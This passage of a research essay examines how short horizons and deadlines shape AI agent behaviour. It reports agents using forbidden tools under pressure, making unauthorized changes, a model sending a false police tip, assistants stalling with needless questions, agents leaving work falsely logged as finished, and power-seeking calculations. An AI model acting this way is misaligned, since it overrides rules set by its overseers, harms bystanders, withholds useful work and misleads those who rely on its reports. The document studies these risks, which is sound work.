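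With ten rounds to play, the agent does better by taking the sure dollar first, because if it lost the toss it would also lose the income from nine more rounds. A principal who cares about all ten rounds would therefore want a different first move than the one an agent programmed to consider only three would choose.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also estimate how much longer the agent's horizon must be before it prefers a safer action:

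$$\Delta T \;\propto\; \frac{v}{\beta}$$

Here Δ*T* is the number of extra rounds, *v* is the total reward the agent can expect under its best plan, and β is the safer action's advantage in the probability of surviving the next round. The symbol ∝ means "is roughly proportional to". Halving β from 4 percentage points to 2 about doubles the number of extra rounds the agent needs before it prefers the safer action.

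The horizon may need to be much longer to change the agent's behavior. In the assistant example, the agent keeps choosing the extreme answer at low budgets until its horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. Asking for more detail raises its chance of surviving a round by only 5 percentage points over the extreme answer, so the switch is worthwhile only if there is a lot of future reward to protect.

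Lengthening the horizon is one of the remedies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider. If the designer chose a short horizon to discourage power-seeking, lengthening it works against that aim. It also takes more computation, although the amount needed for an exact solution grows only polynomially with the number of rounds.

Their other remedy is to change the rewards. They assume that the designer can see how satisfied the user is but not which reply the agent chose. A larger penalty for the worst outcome has no effect, as the previous section explained. A bonus for satisfying the user doesn't help either, because it also makes the extreme answer more attractive.

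The designer can instead reward an outcome that the extreme answer never produces. In this example, only asking for more detail produces a neutral user, so the designer can attach a bonus to that outcome. With one round left and a budget of 10, a bonus of more than 8 points raises the value of asking above 9, so the assistant asks.

The bonus prevents the worst outcome, but the user then gets 1 point from a vague question instead of an average of 4.5 points from the extreme answer. On average, the bonus benefits the user only if the true harm of a very bad answer exceeds 170 points, perhaps because it does harm after the conversation ends. If every safe action shared some possible outcome with the harmful one, Jarne Ornia and colleagues could not guarantee that any change to the rewards would work. A designer who could see which reply the agent gave could instead reward the moderate answer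 directly.

These results depend on a simple model with a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that always finds the best plan. They show that limited liability can produce such choices, but not how often real agents make them.

### Too much caution

Survival pressure can also make an agent too careful. When the assistant has many rounds ahead and little goodwill, it keeps asking for more detail. Each request earns only 1 point but cannot end the conversation. The moderate answer earns 7 points on average, but with a goodwill budget of 20 or less, it has a 10% chance of driving the user away. The user therefore has to put up with vague questions until the assistant has enough goodwill to risk a useful answer.

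In the model, a large enough budget removes both problems, because the agent can withstand any loss and chooses the action with the highest average reward. An agent with a small budget tends to take risks when few rounds are left and to avoid them when many are left.

*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026) uses a similar idea to explain the decisions people make in poverty. As resources shrink, well-being at some point drops steeply and then levels out at its lowest level. Someone just above the drop has good reason to avoid risks, while someone at the bottom has little left to lose.

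An agent's caution can also harm others. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had language-model agents act as fifteen depositors in a bank that would survive if enough of them left their money in. Over twelve rounds, each could withdraw to protect itself, but large withdrawals forced the bank to sell assets at a discount and left it weaker for those who stayed. The bank failed in 77% of episodes. When depositors could form coalitions whose members committed to keeping their money in the bank, the failure rate fell to 26%.

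## How language models act when the end is known or near

In the Last Moment problem, an agent behaves well until the last step and then jumps, because its objective leaves out everything that follows. If language models reason the same way, their behavior should change when they know an interaction is about to end. Researchers have looked for such changes in games with a fixed number of rounds and in tasks where an agent is short of time.

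A model may act differently near the end for reasons other than neglect. Suppose the web-service agent shares a pool of spare servers with another team's agent. At five minutes to five, it might take all the servers as a strategic move, because the other agent has no time left to retaliate. It might also skip a safety check out of haste, because it cannot run the check and still finish by five. It might do this even if a crash at three in the morning counted fully toward its objective. The agent neglects the future only if it ignores the crash because the crash comes after five.

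### Backward induction

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In a standard version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

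When the same players meet repeatedly, each has a reason to cooperate, because the other can punish a defection in later rounds. In the last of ten rounds, no punishment can follow, so a self-interested player defects. Both players can foresee this, so cooperating in round nine cannot win cooperation in round ten, and they should defect in round nine as well. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it get 10 points each, while two who always cooperate get 30 each.

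The full argument works only if each player expects the other to reason in the same way, and many opponents don't reason that way. A player using tit for tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player who always defects against this strategy gets 14 points, while one who always cooperates gets 30. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting gets 32, so a self-interested player facing tit for tat should defect only in the last round.

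This resembles the jump in the Last Moment problem, except that the harm occurs while the game is still being scored. A player who defects in round ten takes points from the partner immediately. The end matters because the partner can no longer respond.

### The tenth round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and analyzed 7,668 ten-round sequences. The games included several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared fund. Each prompt gave the total number of rounds, the current round and the full history of play. The table shows how often eight of the models cooperated.

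| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

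Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in all 61 sequences in the tenth. The wording of the Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed, from "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect". Gemini 3 Pro's play was close to the best reply to tit for tat, whereas full backward induction would have led it to defect from the start. GPT-5 Nano did defect from the start, but a model that never thought about the number of rounds could do the same.

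The Claude Opus models still cooperated about 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people, according to Affonso. The approaching end did not necessarily cause all of the models' last-round defections, because every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against scripted opponents, some of which defect regularly. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% of the time after its opponent defected. Its cooperation had already fallen to 71% by round two.

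The change in cooperation from round nine to round ten is a better measure of the effect of the end. Opus 4.6 made one more cooperative choice in round ten than in round nine, across 72 sequences. Opus 4.5 cooperated somewhat less in round ten, and Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often. Sonnet 4.6, the next version, cooperated equally often in both rounds, so a result for one version may not hold for its successor.

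Affonso suggests that the Opus models may value cooperation for its own sake, since they mention fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning even in the last round. He adds that his experiment cannot rule out that they are simply not inclined to apply backward induction to these choices. The difference matters in practice because, if a model has merely overlooked the incentive to defect, a prompt that points it out could end the cooperation.

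Some models plan for the last round before play begins. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. When asked for selfish strategies in a public goods game, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote programs that cooperated far more than those of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini in every round except the last. In the last round, Gemini's programs were slightly more likely than the others to defect.

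Smaller models may not reason about the last round at all. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters play a ten-round public goods game. Each of four players receives 20 tokens per round, and every token contributed to the fund returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player who contributes a token therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the other three gain 1.2 in total.

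At all but one of the randomness settings Teo tried, the largest model contributed its usual amount in the last round, even when the prompt said it was the last. But the same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the game had no fixed end and only a stated chance of continuing. Teo suggests that backward induction may appear only in more capable models. The Gemini results fit this idea, though the Claude Opus results show that a capable model does not have to defect.

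### A last payment that decides the outcome

Defecting in the last round can go against a player's own interest. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game of shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left; otherwise, they all lose everything with probability *p*. The group reaches the target exactly if everyone contributes 2 units in every round.

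Six copies of Qwen3-235B usually paid 2 units each per round for nine rounds, and then almost all of them paid nothing in the tenth. They reached the target in 2% of their games, although every group would have reached it if each copy had paid as much in the tenth round as in the ninth.

A copy that expects the other five to stop has no reason to pay. Huynh and colleagues also placed a single Qwen3-235B beside five scripted partners who always paid 2 units, and it stopped again. After nine payments it had 22 units left. If its partners continued as before, a tenth payment would have left it with 20 units for certain. Without that payment, it kept an average of 22 × (1 − *p*) units, where *p* is the risk of losing them all. That average is 19.8 units at the lowest risk in these games (10%) and 2.2 at the highest (90%), so paying was the better choice on average at every level of risk.

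Huynh and colleagues found that when the model played with copies of itself, it skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the other players' fair shares were enough. They conclude that skipping depends on the round number. The model may have learned that players defect at the end without working out whether defecting would raise its payoff in this game. Neglect does not explain the choice, because the possible loss counts toward the model's own payoff. Exploiting the partners does not explain it well either, since the model can expect to lose by doing so.

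The habit also depended on wording. When the researchers removed two phrases that suggested an equal split, the Qwen3-235B groups paid much more and reached the target.

Skipping the last payment can hurt the rest of the group. In games that mixed two models, when the pool was one round of fair payments short of the target going into the last round, Qwen3-235B paid nothing in 92% of cases, compared with 0.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite copies never missed the target, but groups of five copies and one Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games. GPT-5.6 Luna also skipped last payments, but mostly when the group did not need them.

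### Using up a shared stock

A game with a shared stock is closer to the situation of a successor, who must start with whatever the first agents leave. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) placed 540 agents in groups of four. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. In each of eight periods, every agent could request up to 36 units from a shared store, which then partly refilled.

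In one condition, an agent could use its materials only in the period when it received them. In another, it had a reserve that started at 50 units, grew with each request and shrank by 20 units per period. An agent whose reserve reached zero dropped out permanently. A third condition described the same reserve without explaining what happened to the materials.

Without a reserve, Claude agents requested 17.7 units more in the final period than their average in the middle of the game. They had been taking roughly 15 units per period, so their requests more than doubled. With a reserve, the increase was 6.0 units. Llama agents requested 9.2 units more without a reserve and 0.6 more with one. Nova agents' requests fell over time without a reserve and rose slightly with one.

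Downes and colleagues caution that they had not planned these comparisons in advance. They also calculated the standard errors as though all the agents were independent, but members of a group share a store, so their choices are related and the true errors are larger. Correcting for this can at most double the errors in groups of four. Claude's standard errors were 1.1 without a reserve and 0.6 with one, so its jump and the reduction in that jump would both remain clear after doubling. Llama's were 1.6 and 2.7, and doubling them would make the reduction in its jump unclear.

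The jump is hard to interpret. The program granted every request in full, whatever was in the store, and the store could never collapse. One agent's requests therefore could not affect another agent, although the prompt described a shared store. Downes and colleagues suggest that the agents cooperated, as such a description usually calls for, until the end of the game removed the reason to do so.

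It is also unclear why the reserve reduced the jump. A large final request did an agent no harm and only added to its reserve. The reserve condition also gave agents more arithmetic to do and showed them their balance in every period, which may have led them to keep their requests steady. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects from the effect of having something at stake.

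Emptying a shared stock at the end is not always selfish, because it can earn every player more. In the shared-resource game of Willis and colleagues, players choose between restrained and intensive extraction for 20 rounds. When the stock is full and everyone shows restraint, each player earns 2 points that round and the stock recovers completely. If everyone extracts intensively, each earns 4 points but the stock cannot recover.

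The group therefore earns the most by restraining itself for 19 rounds and emptying the stock in the last. Each player then gets 42 points, compared with 40 for restraint throughout. An agent that wanted only the highest total for its group would do the same.

Suppose a second group of the same size needs the stock for another 20 rounds. Each of its members could have earned at least 40 points but now gets none, so that each member of the first group could gain 2. The score gives no value to the remaining stock, so a model that scores perfectly has done what the designers asked. The neglect is in the objective, and the model's play doesn't show whether it would have spared the stock for a successor.

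### Cutting corners to finish on time

A deadline can also lead an agent to break rules because the permitted way of doing the task takes too long. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested whether pressure leads agents to use forbidden tools. Each of its 979 scenarios gives the agent a task and two tools that are supposed to complete it. The instructions forbid one tool and explain the harm it would cause, in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The permitted tool always returns an error that the agent cannot fix.

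The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Time is one of six kinds of pressure. In the time-pressure messages, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away, and the consequences of delay get worse. The other kinds of pressure include financial losses, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent.

Across all six kinds of pressure, the models had used the forbidden tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios by the end of the messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79.0%. Every kind of pressure raised the rate for the four models that Sehwag and colleagues examined most closely.

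The models almost always acknowledged that the forbidden tools were unsafe, so ignorance does not explain these choices. Haste explains them only in part, because more time would not have helped an agent whose permitted tool never works. The agent also gets up to 156 turns in the full test, compared with 12 in the baseline without pressure, so some of the increase may come from repeated failure and extra opportunities. But Sehwag and colleagues report that agents often turned to the forbidden tool as soon as the pressure began, which extra opportunities alone would not explain.

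The deadline's effect is clearer in an example from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026). An agent has to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning, but a strict rule forbids flying. After several searches, it finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and it decides to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the urgency but left the agent without a permitted route, it declined the task and explained why.

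Jiang and Tang created similar conflicts in travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and a medical setting, and measured the share of applicable safety rules that each agent followed. Under high pressure, this share fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 61% to 69%, and Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this conclusion less well because its success rate fell from 66% to 59%. The success rates also count justified refusals of impossible tasks, so rule-breaking may not explain all of GPT-4o's increase.

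To test the role of pressure, Jiang and Tang kept urgent messages and tool failures away from the part of the agent that plans. This reduced the fall in rule-following from 22 percentage points to about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only from 17 to 15 for GPT-4o. Exposure to pressure therefore seems to account for much of the fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro and little of it in GPT-4o. The tests combined deadlines with scarce resources, faulty tools and insistent users, so these figures do not isolate the effect of deadlines. Both models are also well behind current ones.

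Extra time would remove the conflict in the Tokyo example. If the traveler could arrive at two in the afternoon, the agent could book the train and obey the rule. But a neglectful agent with extra time would still have no reason to prevent harm that occurs after its deadline.

### How much of this is neglect

The jump in requests from the shared store is the most plausible case of neglect in these experiments, though nobody was waiting to use what remained. Gemini 3 Pro's defections look like strategy. They lowered its opponents' scores during the game, and an agent that cared about its own score indefinitely would also have defected if it never expected to meet those opponents again. The pressure tests mainly concern haste and the willingness to break a rule when the permitted method fails.

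There is therefore little direct evidence that language models neglect costs that come after a deadline. The games show that some models can recognize the end and change their behavior completely in a single round. Such a model could exploit a deadline if its objective did not extend past it. But the results for the Claude Opus models show that knowing about the end is not enough to produce this change.

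A modified resource game could test for neglect more directly. Each agent would manage a stock alone, with nobody to exploit or fear and ample time for every decision. Half would learn that another group will depend on the stock afterward, and half that nobody will use it again. An agent that gives weight to its successors would leave more in the first case, while a neglectful agent would empty the stock in both.

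## Finished tasks that leave damage or work behind

In the games with a known last round, nobody was affected afterward by what the agents left behind. Office and programming tasks are closer to ordinary use, because researchers can inspect the mailbox or the code after a task counts as done. A bad result may mean that the agent gave no weight to what happens after its deadline, but the agent may also have made a mistake, misunderstood what it was allowed to do, or followed habits from training in which grading ended too early.

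### Unrequested changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models attempted each task once. They met the goal in 89.2% of the 2,211 runs, but in 15.2% of all runs they made a change the user had not authorized. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included such a change.

Each task has a list of authorized changes and a separate list of conditions that the final state must meet. After a run, a program extracts every successful change from the agent's log and replays them in sequence on a copy of the starting state. It checks whether the result meets the conditions, then compares the agent's changes with the authorized ones. Any unauthorized change counts as a side effect, except bookkeeping such as marking an answered email as read.

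In one task, a client emails a complaint about a service that times out, and the user asks the agent to reply. The company also has an open ticket about the complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then added a comment to the ticket. A checker that looked only for the reply would have passed all four.

The 12.8% figure depends heavily on the 45 tasks with ambiguous requests. For example, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the third-quarter plan when there are two. The agent should ask which one the user means, and any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorized. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as meeting the goal, even if the agent forwards the wrong email. Of the 252 runs that met the goal and had a side effect, 192 were on these tasks. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of the runs that met the goal had a side effect.

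People do not always agree on what a request authorizes. Three people judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, and a majority gave a clear answer on 78 of them. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 and would have allowed the other six, which the benchmark flagged.

A short horizon poorly explains the ticket comment, because the agent took an extra step that did nothing for its goal. An agent that neglects later consequences would instead save steps and leave the resulting problems to someone else. Guessing between two emails fits neglect better, because asking delays the task and a wrong guess causes trouble only afterward.

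But the instructions also made a large difference. All the models had been told in general terms to ask if a request was ambiguous. In a follow-up test, the researchers told three of them to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organization or changing anything the user had not named. Side effects fell by 52 to 71%, and the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how the models understood what they were allowed to do. This does not rule out neglect, since an agent that cares only about finishing the task may still obey an explicit rule.

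### A false tip to the police

In about half of the SABench runs with side effects, at least one side effect was visible to someone outside the organization, and no rollback tool can fully undo such an effect.

The effects of a test can outlast it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one July test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

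The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of these actions minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The agent may have mistaken a live website for part of the test, or it may have known the site was real and given no weight to anything outside the test. Either would lead it to send the tip, so we cannot tell from the incident alone which was the cause. The delay is easier to explain, because a prompt check of what the agent had sent could have found the tip, whatever its reasons for sending it.

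### Building on an agent's own code

In software work, each agent starts from the code its predecessor left. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues measured how this affects later maintenance. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects.

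Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code in which the original developers had done the earlier tasks and once from code in which it had done them itself. The instructions, limits and tests were the same both times, and the agent never saw the tests. Every task began in a fresh session, so the agent remembered nothing from earlier tasks.

Pan and colleagues first checked that the developers' changes, applied in order, passed the tests for each task and all earlier ones. They dropped a few tests that later changes had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code caused the failure.

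Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of results. The first two columns of percentages show how often the agent solved the new task and also passed all earlier tests. The last column compares success on the new task alone.

| Later tasks | Pairs | From developers' code | From agent's own code | Difference, earlier tests included | Difference, new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
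| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 points | −5.6 points |
| Agent's code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 points | −7.6 points |
| Agent's code passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 points | −1.4 points |

All ten combinations of system and model solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own code. The average loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance differences between runs do not explain the loss, because on the first task, where both versions start from identical code, the gap was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

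The 14.0-point loss comes partly from the scoring, because an agent that inherits a failing test cannot succeed without also repairing the old fault. But inherited faults also made the new task harder, as the 7.6-point loss shows.

The gap disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests. Pan and colleagues then removed 10 tasks that earlier changes had already solved and 18 that they could not check. In the remaining pairs, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). Code that passes its tests is therefore unlikely to make later work much harder, at least over three tasks.

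Most of the damage in SWE-Maintain seems to come from tasks that the agent had failed, even if it believed it had finished them. At the start of the second task, the inherited code fails the earlier tests only if the agent failed the first task. In 28% of all cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task.

When an agent fails its own task, error is the more likely cause. A short horizon does not explain the failure, because failing lowers the agent's result before the deadline. The hidden tests made errors harder to catch. In one sequence, Claude Code had to add a function that reads a list of code changes from text. Its function dropped the line endings when it split the text, and the tests failed. In the next task, Claude Code found this faulty method in its own code, used it again and failed again. It succeeded when it started from the developers'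 code instead.

Another sequence looks more like neglect. Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined replacements for some outdated names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the places the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained newer code that relied on the replacements, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version.

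The agent's narrow fix completed its own task and left the rest of the work to its successor. But the agent may not have foreseen that later code would use the old names. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which human and agent code both pass at first but only the human code supports a later change. It reports that standard measures of code quality, such as complexity and length, generally do not explain these differences.

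### Programs that become harder to extend

An agent can also leave working code that a successor has to untangle. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models write 36 programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grew, over 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent received its own earlier code and the new requirements, but could not see its earlier reasoning or the tests.

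Orlanski and colleagues measured code quality in two ways. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the agent repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options.

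The agents' code was on average 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 public Python projects written by humans. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects with enough history to measure. The comparison is rough because an agent added a whole set of features at each stage, while the human samples are single changes from projects' histories.

It is also unclear how much harm the erosion did. It was almost uncorrelated with whether the agent passed the next stage, and only weakly correlated (0.17) with how much the next stage cost. The average cost per stage grew 2.2 times from the first stage to the last, but the programs were also getting larger.

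The instructions gave agents little reason to prepare for later stages. They told them to satisfy the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Even an agent that cared about its successors might have taken this literally.

Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for clean, documented code that would be easy to pick up, and listed bad habits to avoid. With GPT-5.5, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code started out better and then declined at about the same rate. Unclear instructions therefore explain some of the poor quality but not the decline. Limited skill or habits from training on single tasks could explain the decline, but the study did not test either.

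### Outdated instructions that nobody corrects

An agent sometimes finds a problem that someone else left and could fix it for whoever comes next. For example, many software projects contain an instruction file that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. If developers move a folder and forget to update the file, every later agent will be directed to the wrong place.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real instruction files that gave outdated locations. They had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix small bugs in the projects containing these files. The agent used the outdated location in 133 runs and recovered in 130 of them, typically after two more tool calls. It mentioned the outdated instruction in its final report in only 21 runs, and it never corrected the file or suggested that someone else should.

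An outdated test command adds only a little work to any one session. Sonnet used 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one. But the next agent that needs the command faces the same problem. If correcting the command took two calls, the correction would save that many the first time another agent used it.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, so a grader that checked only whether the bug was fixed would have missed the difference. It would also have missed that in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the repair ran no tests.

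This behavior resembles neglect, since the agent could have saved its successors some work with little extra effort. But the user had asked only for a bug fix, and SABench would count an unrequested edit to another file as a side effect. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated parts of a file in its reports, and often said it had left them alone because they were not part of the bug.

An agent that is unsure whether it may edit the file can still report the problem in one sentence, so how often it reports the problem is better evidence of neglect than whether it edits the file. Sonnet's reporting seemed to depend on when it found the problem. When the bug report named the faulty function, Sonnet usually came across the outdated command while checking its repair, and it mentioned the problem in 17 of 20 runs. When the report was vague, Sonnet came across the command earlier, while reproducing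 the bug, and mentioned it in none of 20 runs.

Later agents would have benefited equally in both cases, so a lack of concern for them does not explain the contrast. Sonnet may have forgotten the earlier problem, or thought it irrelevant to a report about the repair. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two kinds of bug report involved different bugs.

### What a successor needs to know

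Even when the code has no faults, a successor may have to work out what the previous agent did. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent at 181 points in 75 coding tasks and gave the unfinished code to a second agent. Some successors received only the code, while others also received the first agent's full log or notes based on it.

Successors with a log or notes needed 20 to 59% fewer steps, counting both actions and their results. When both agents ran on the same Qwen model, the median fell from 99 steps to 41 with the full log and 53 with a written summary. The success rate improved less, from 46.4% to 52.5% with the log and 51.4% with the summary. A full log can make each step more expensive, because the successor has more text to process. *The Handoff Tax* (2026), which studies similar handovers, found that with GPT models, a successor's steps cost 1.6 times as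 much after a full log as after a compact summary.

In the Qwen example, the successor needed nearly twice as many steps without a summary as with one, so an agent that leaves no notes could create considerable extra work for its successor. The first agent in this experiment did not neglect its successor, because the researchers chose when to stop it and what to pass on.

Notes can do harm if they describe an unsolved problem as solved. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used tasks in which an agent looks up values and enters them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 episodes where agents declared the task done, the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's log recorded as successfully entered.

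The researchers then took 319 unfinished episodes with a wrong value in the grid and had another model continue from each. The successor got 66% of the next few entries right when a note truthfully described the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers altered the log to show that the first agent had already entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The successor then got 44% right, compared with 50% when the log was accurate.

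The wrong entries were errors, and they counted against the first agent too. But these results suggest how an agent could leave work to a successor by making its record look finished. If its deadline came before anyone checked the grid, the altered log would not count against it, and the successor would do worse than with the original log.

### Doubled output at one company

Evidence from a real company is more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

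Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end, about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author did not submit bug fixes more often than new features. If AI-written changes had regularly caused serious trouble within days, these figures should have shown it.

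The share of reversals is an imperfect measure, however. Reversals per developer did rise, though more slowly than pull requests. Reversals also come after the changes they undo, so rapid growth in output can lower their share. Suppose developers reverse 2% of changes three months after making them, and monthly output doubles in that time from 1,000 changes to 2,000. The 20 reversals then make up only 1% of that month's changes, although each change is as likely to be reversed as before.

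The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from 19% to 84%. People can't reverse a change over a problem they haven't noticed, so a stable share of reversals is less reassuring when they review less closely.

Other organizations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed public code from 224 organizations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, whether or not AI had helped write it.

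He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The developers also kept working for the company after each change, so they had reason to care about later trouble even if the AI tools did not. The results therefore do not show what agents would leave behind if they worked alone.

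### How to tell neglect from error

None of these studies isolates the agent's reason for leaving a problem behind. An experiment could isolate it with a fault like the outdated test command, which an agent can repair in one extra step and which affects only later agents. The researchers would keep the code, task and time limit the same and change one other thing at a time. The table shows what it would mean if each change led the agent to repair or report the fault.

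| Change | Likely reason the agent left the fault before |
|---|---|
| Say that a successor will continue from this code | It assumed that nobody would use the code again |
| Point out the outdated line | It had not noticed the line or had forgotten it |
| Say that small repairs are allowed | It thought it lacked permission |
| Count the successor's result in the agent's own score | It gave no weight to what came after its deadline |

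An agent that neglects later costs should respond only to the last change, when the successor's result starts to affect the agent's own score. If the agent knows about the fault and the successor and has permission to act, but does nothing until then, neglect is the best explanation.

Several reasons may apply at once. An agent that has not noticed the line and also believes it lacks permission might respond only if the researchers made both changes, so they would have to test all 16 combinations of the four changes.

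Mentioning a successor could also hint that the user wants tidy code. To reduce this problem, the researchers could use the same contrast as in the modified resource game, telling one group of agents that a successor will continue from the code and the other that nobody will. A fresh agent could then continue from the code in both groups, so that the researchers could measure how much extra work the code actually creates for a successor.

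In the study of outdated instructions, agents reported the problem about 16% of the time. To detect a rise to 30% by the usual statistical standards, such a test would need roughly 140 independent runs per group, and more if many runs used the same few tasks.

Testing whether ending grading early makes agents neglectful would require a training experiment. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, grading one copy only when each task ends and the other partly on how well a successor does afterward. They would then give both copies new tasks without grading. If the first copy left more faults that it knew about and had permission to repair, ending grading early would be the likely cause.

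## Does power pay off too late for a short-horizon agent?

The safety argument for short horizons is that power is useless to an agent if it pays off only after the deadline. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gaining power costs the agent something now and pays off later.
2. The agent gives no weight to payoffs after its deadline.
3. The deadline comes before the payoff.
4. Therefore, the agent does not seek power.

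Suppose the web-service agent clears one queued request per step. It could instead spend three steps taking control of another team's servers and then clear two requests per step. With *k* steps left, it clears *k* requests without the extra servers and 2(*k* − 3) with them, so taking the servers increases the total only if more than six steps remain. The agent takes them with ten steps left, because it then clears 14 requests instead of 10, but leaves them alone with five steps left, because taking them would reduce the total from five to four.

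The third premise is therefore true of some kinds of power and false of others, depending on how quickly they become useful. The first premise can also be false. If the command that clears a request also gave the agent control of the servers, the agent would give up nothing to gain that control. An agent with one step left would then have no reason either to take control or to avoid it.

The second premise requires a real deadline, not just discounting, because an agent that only discounts would still seek power if the later payoff were large enough.

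We assume for now that the agent has the horizon its designers intended, although training could instead give it a goal that extends beyond the episode.

### Holtman's three benefits

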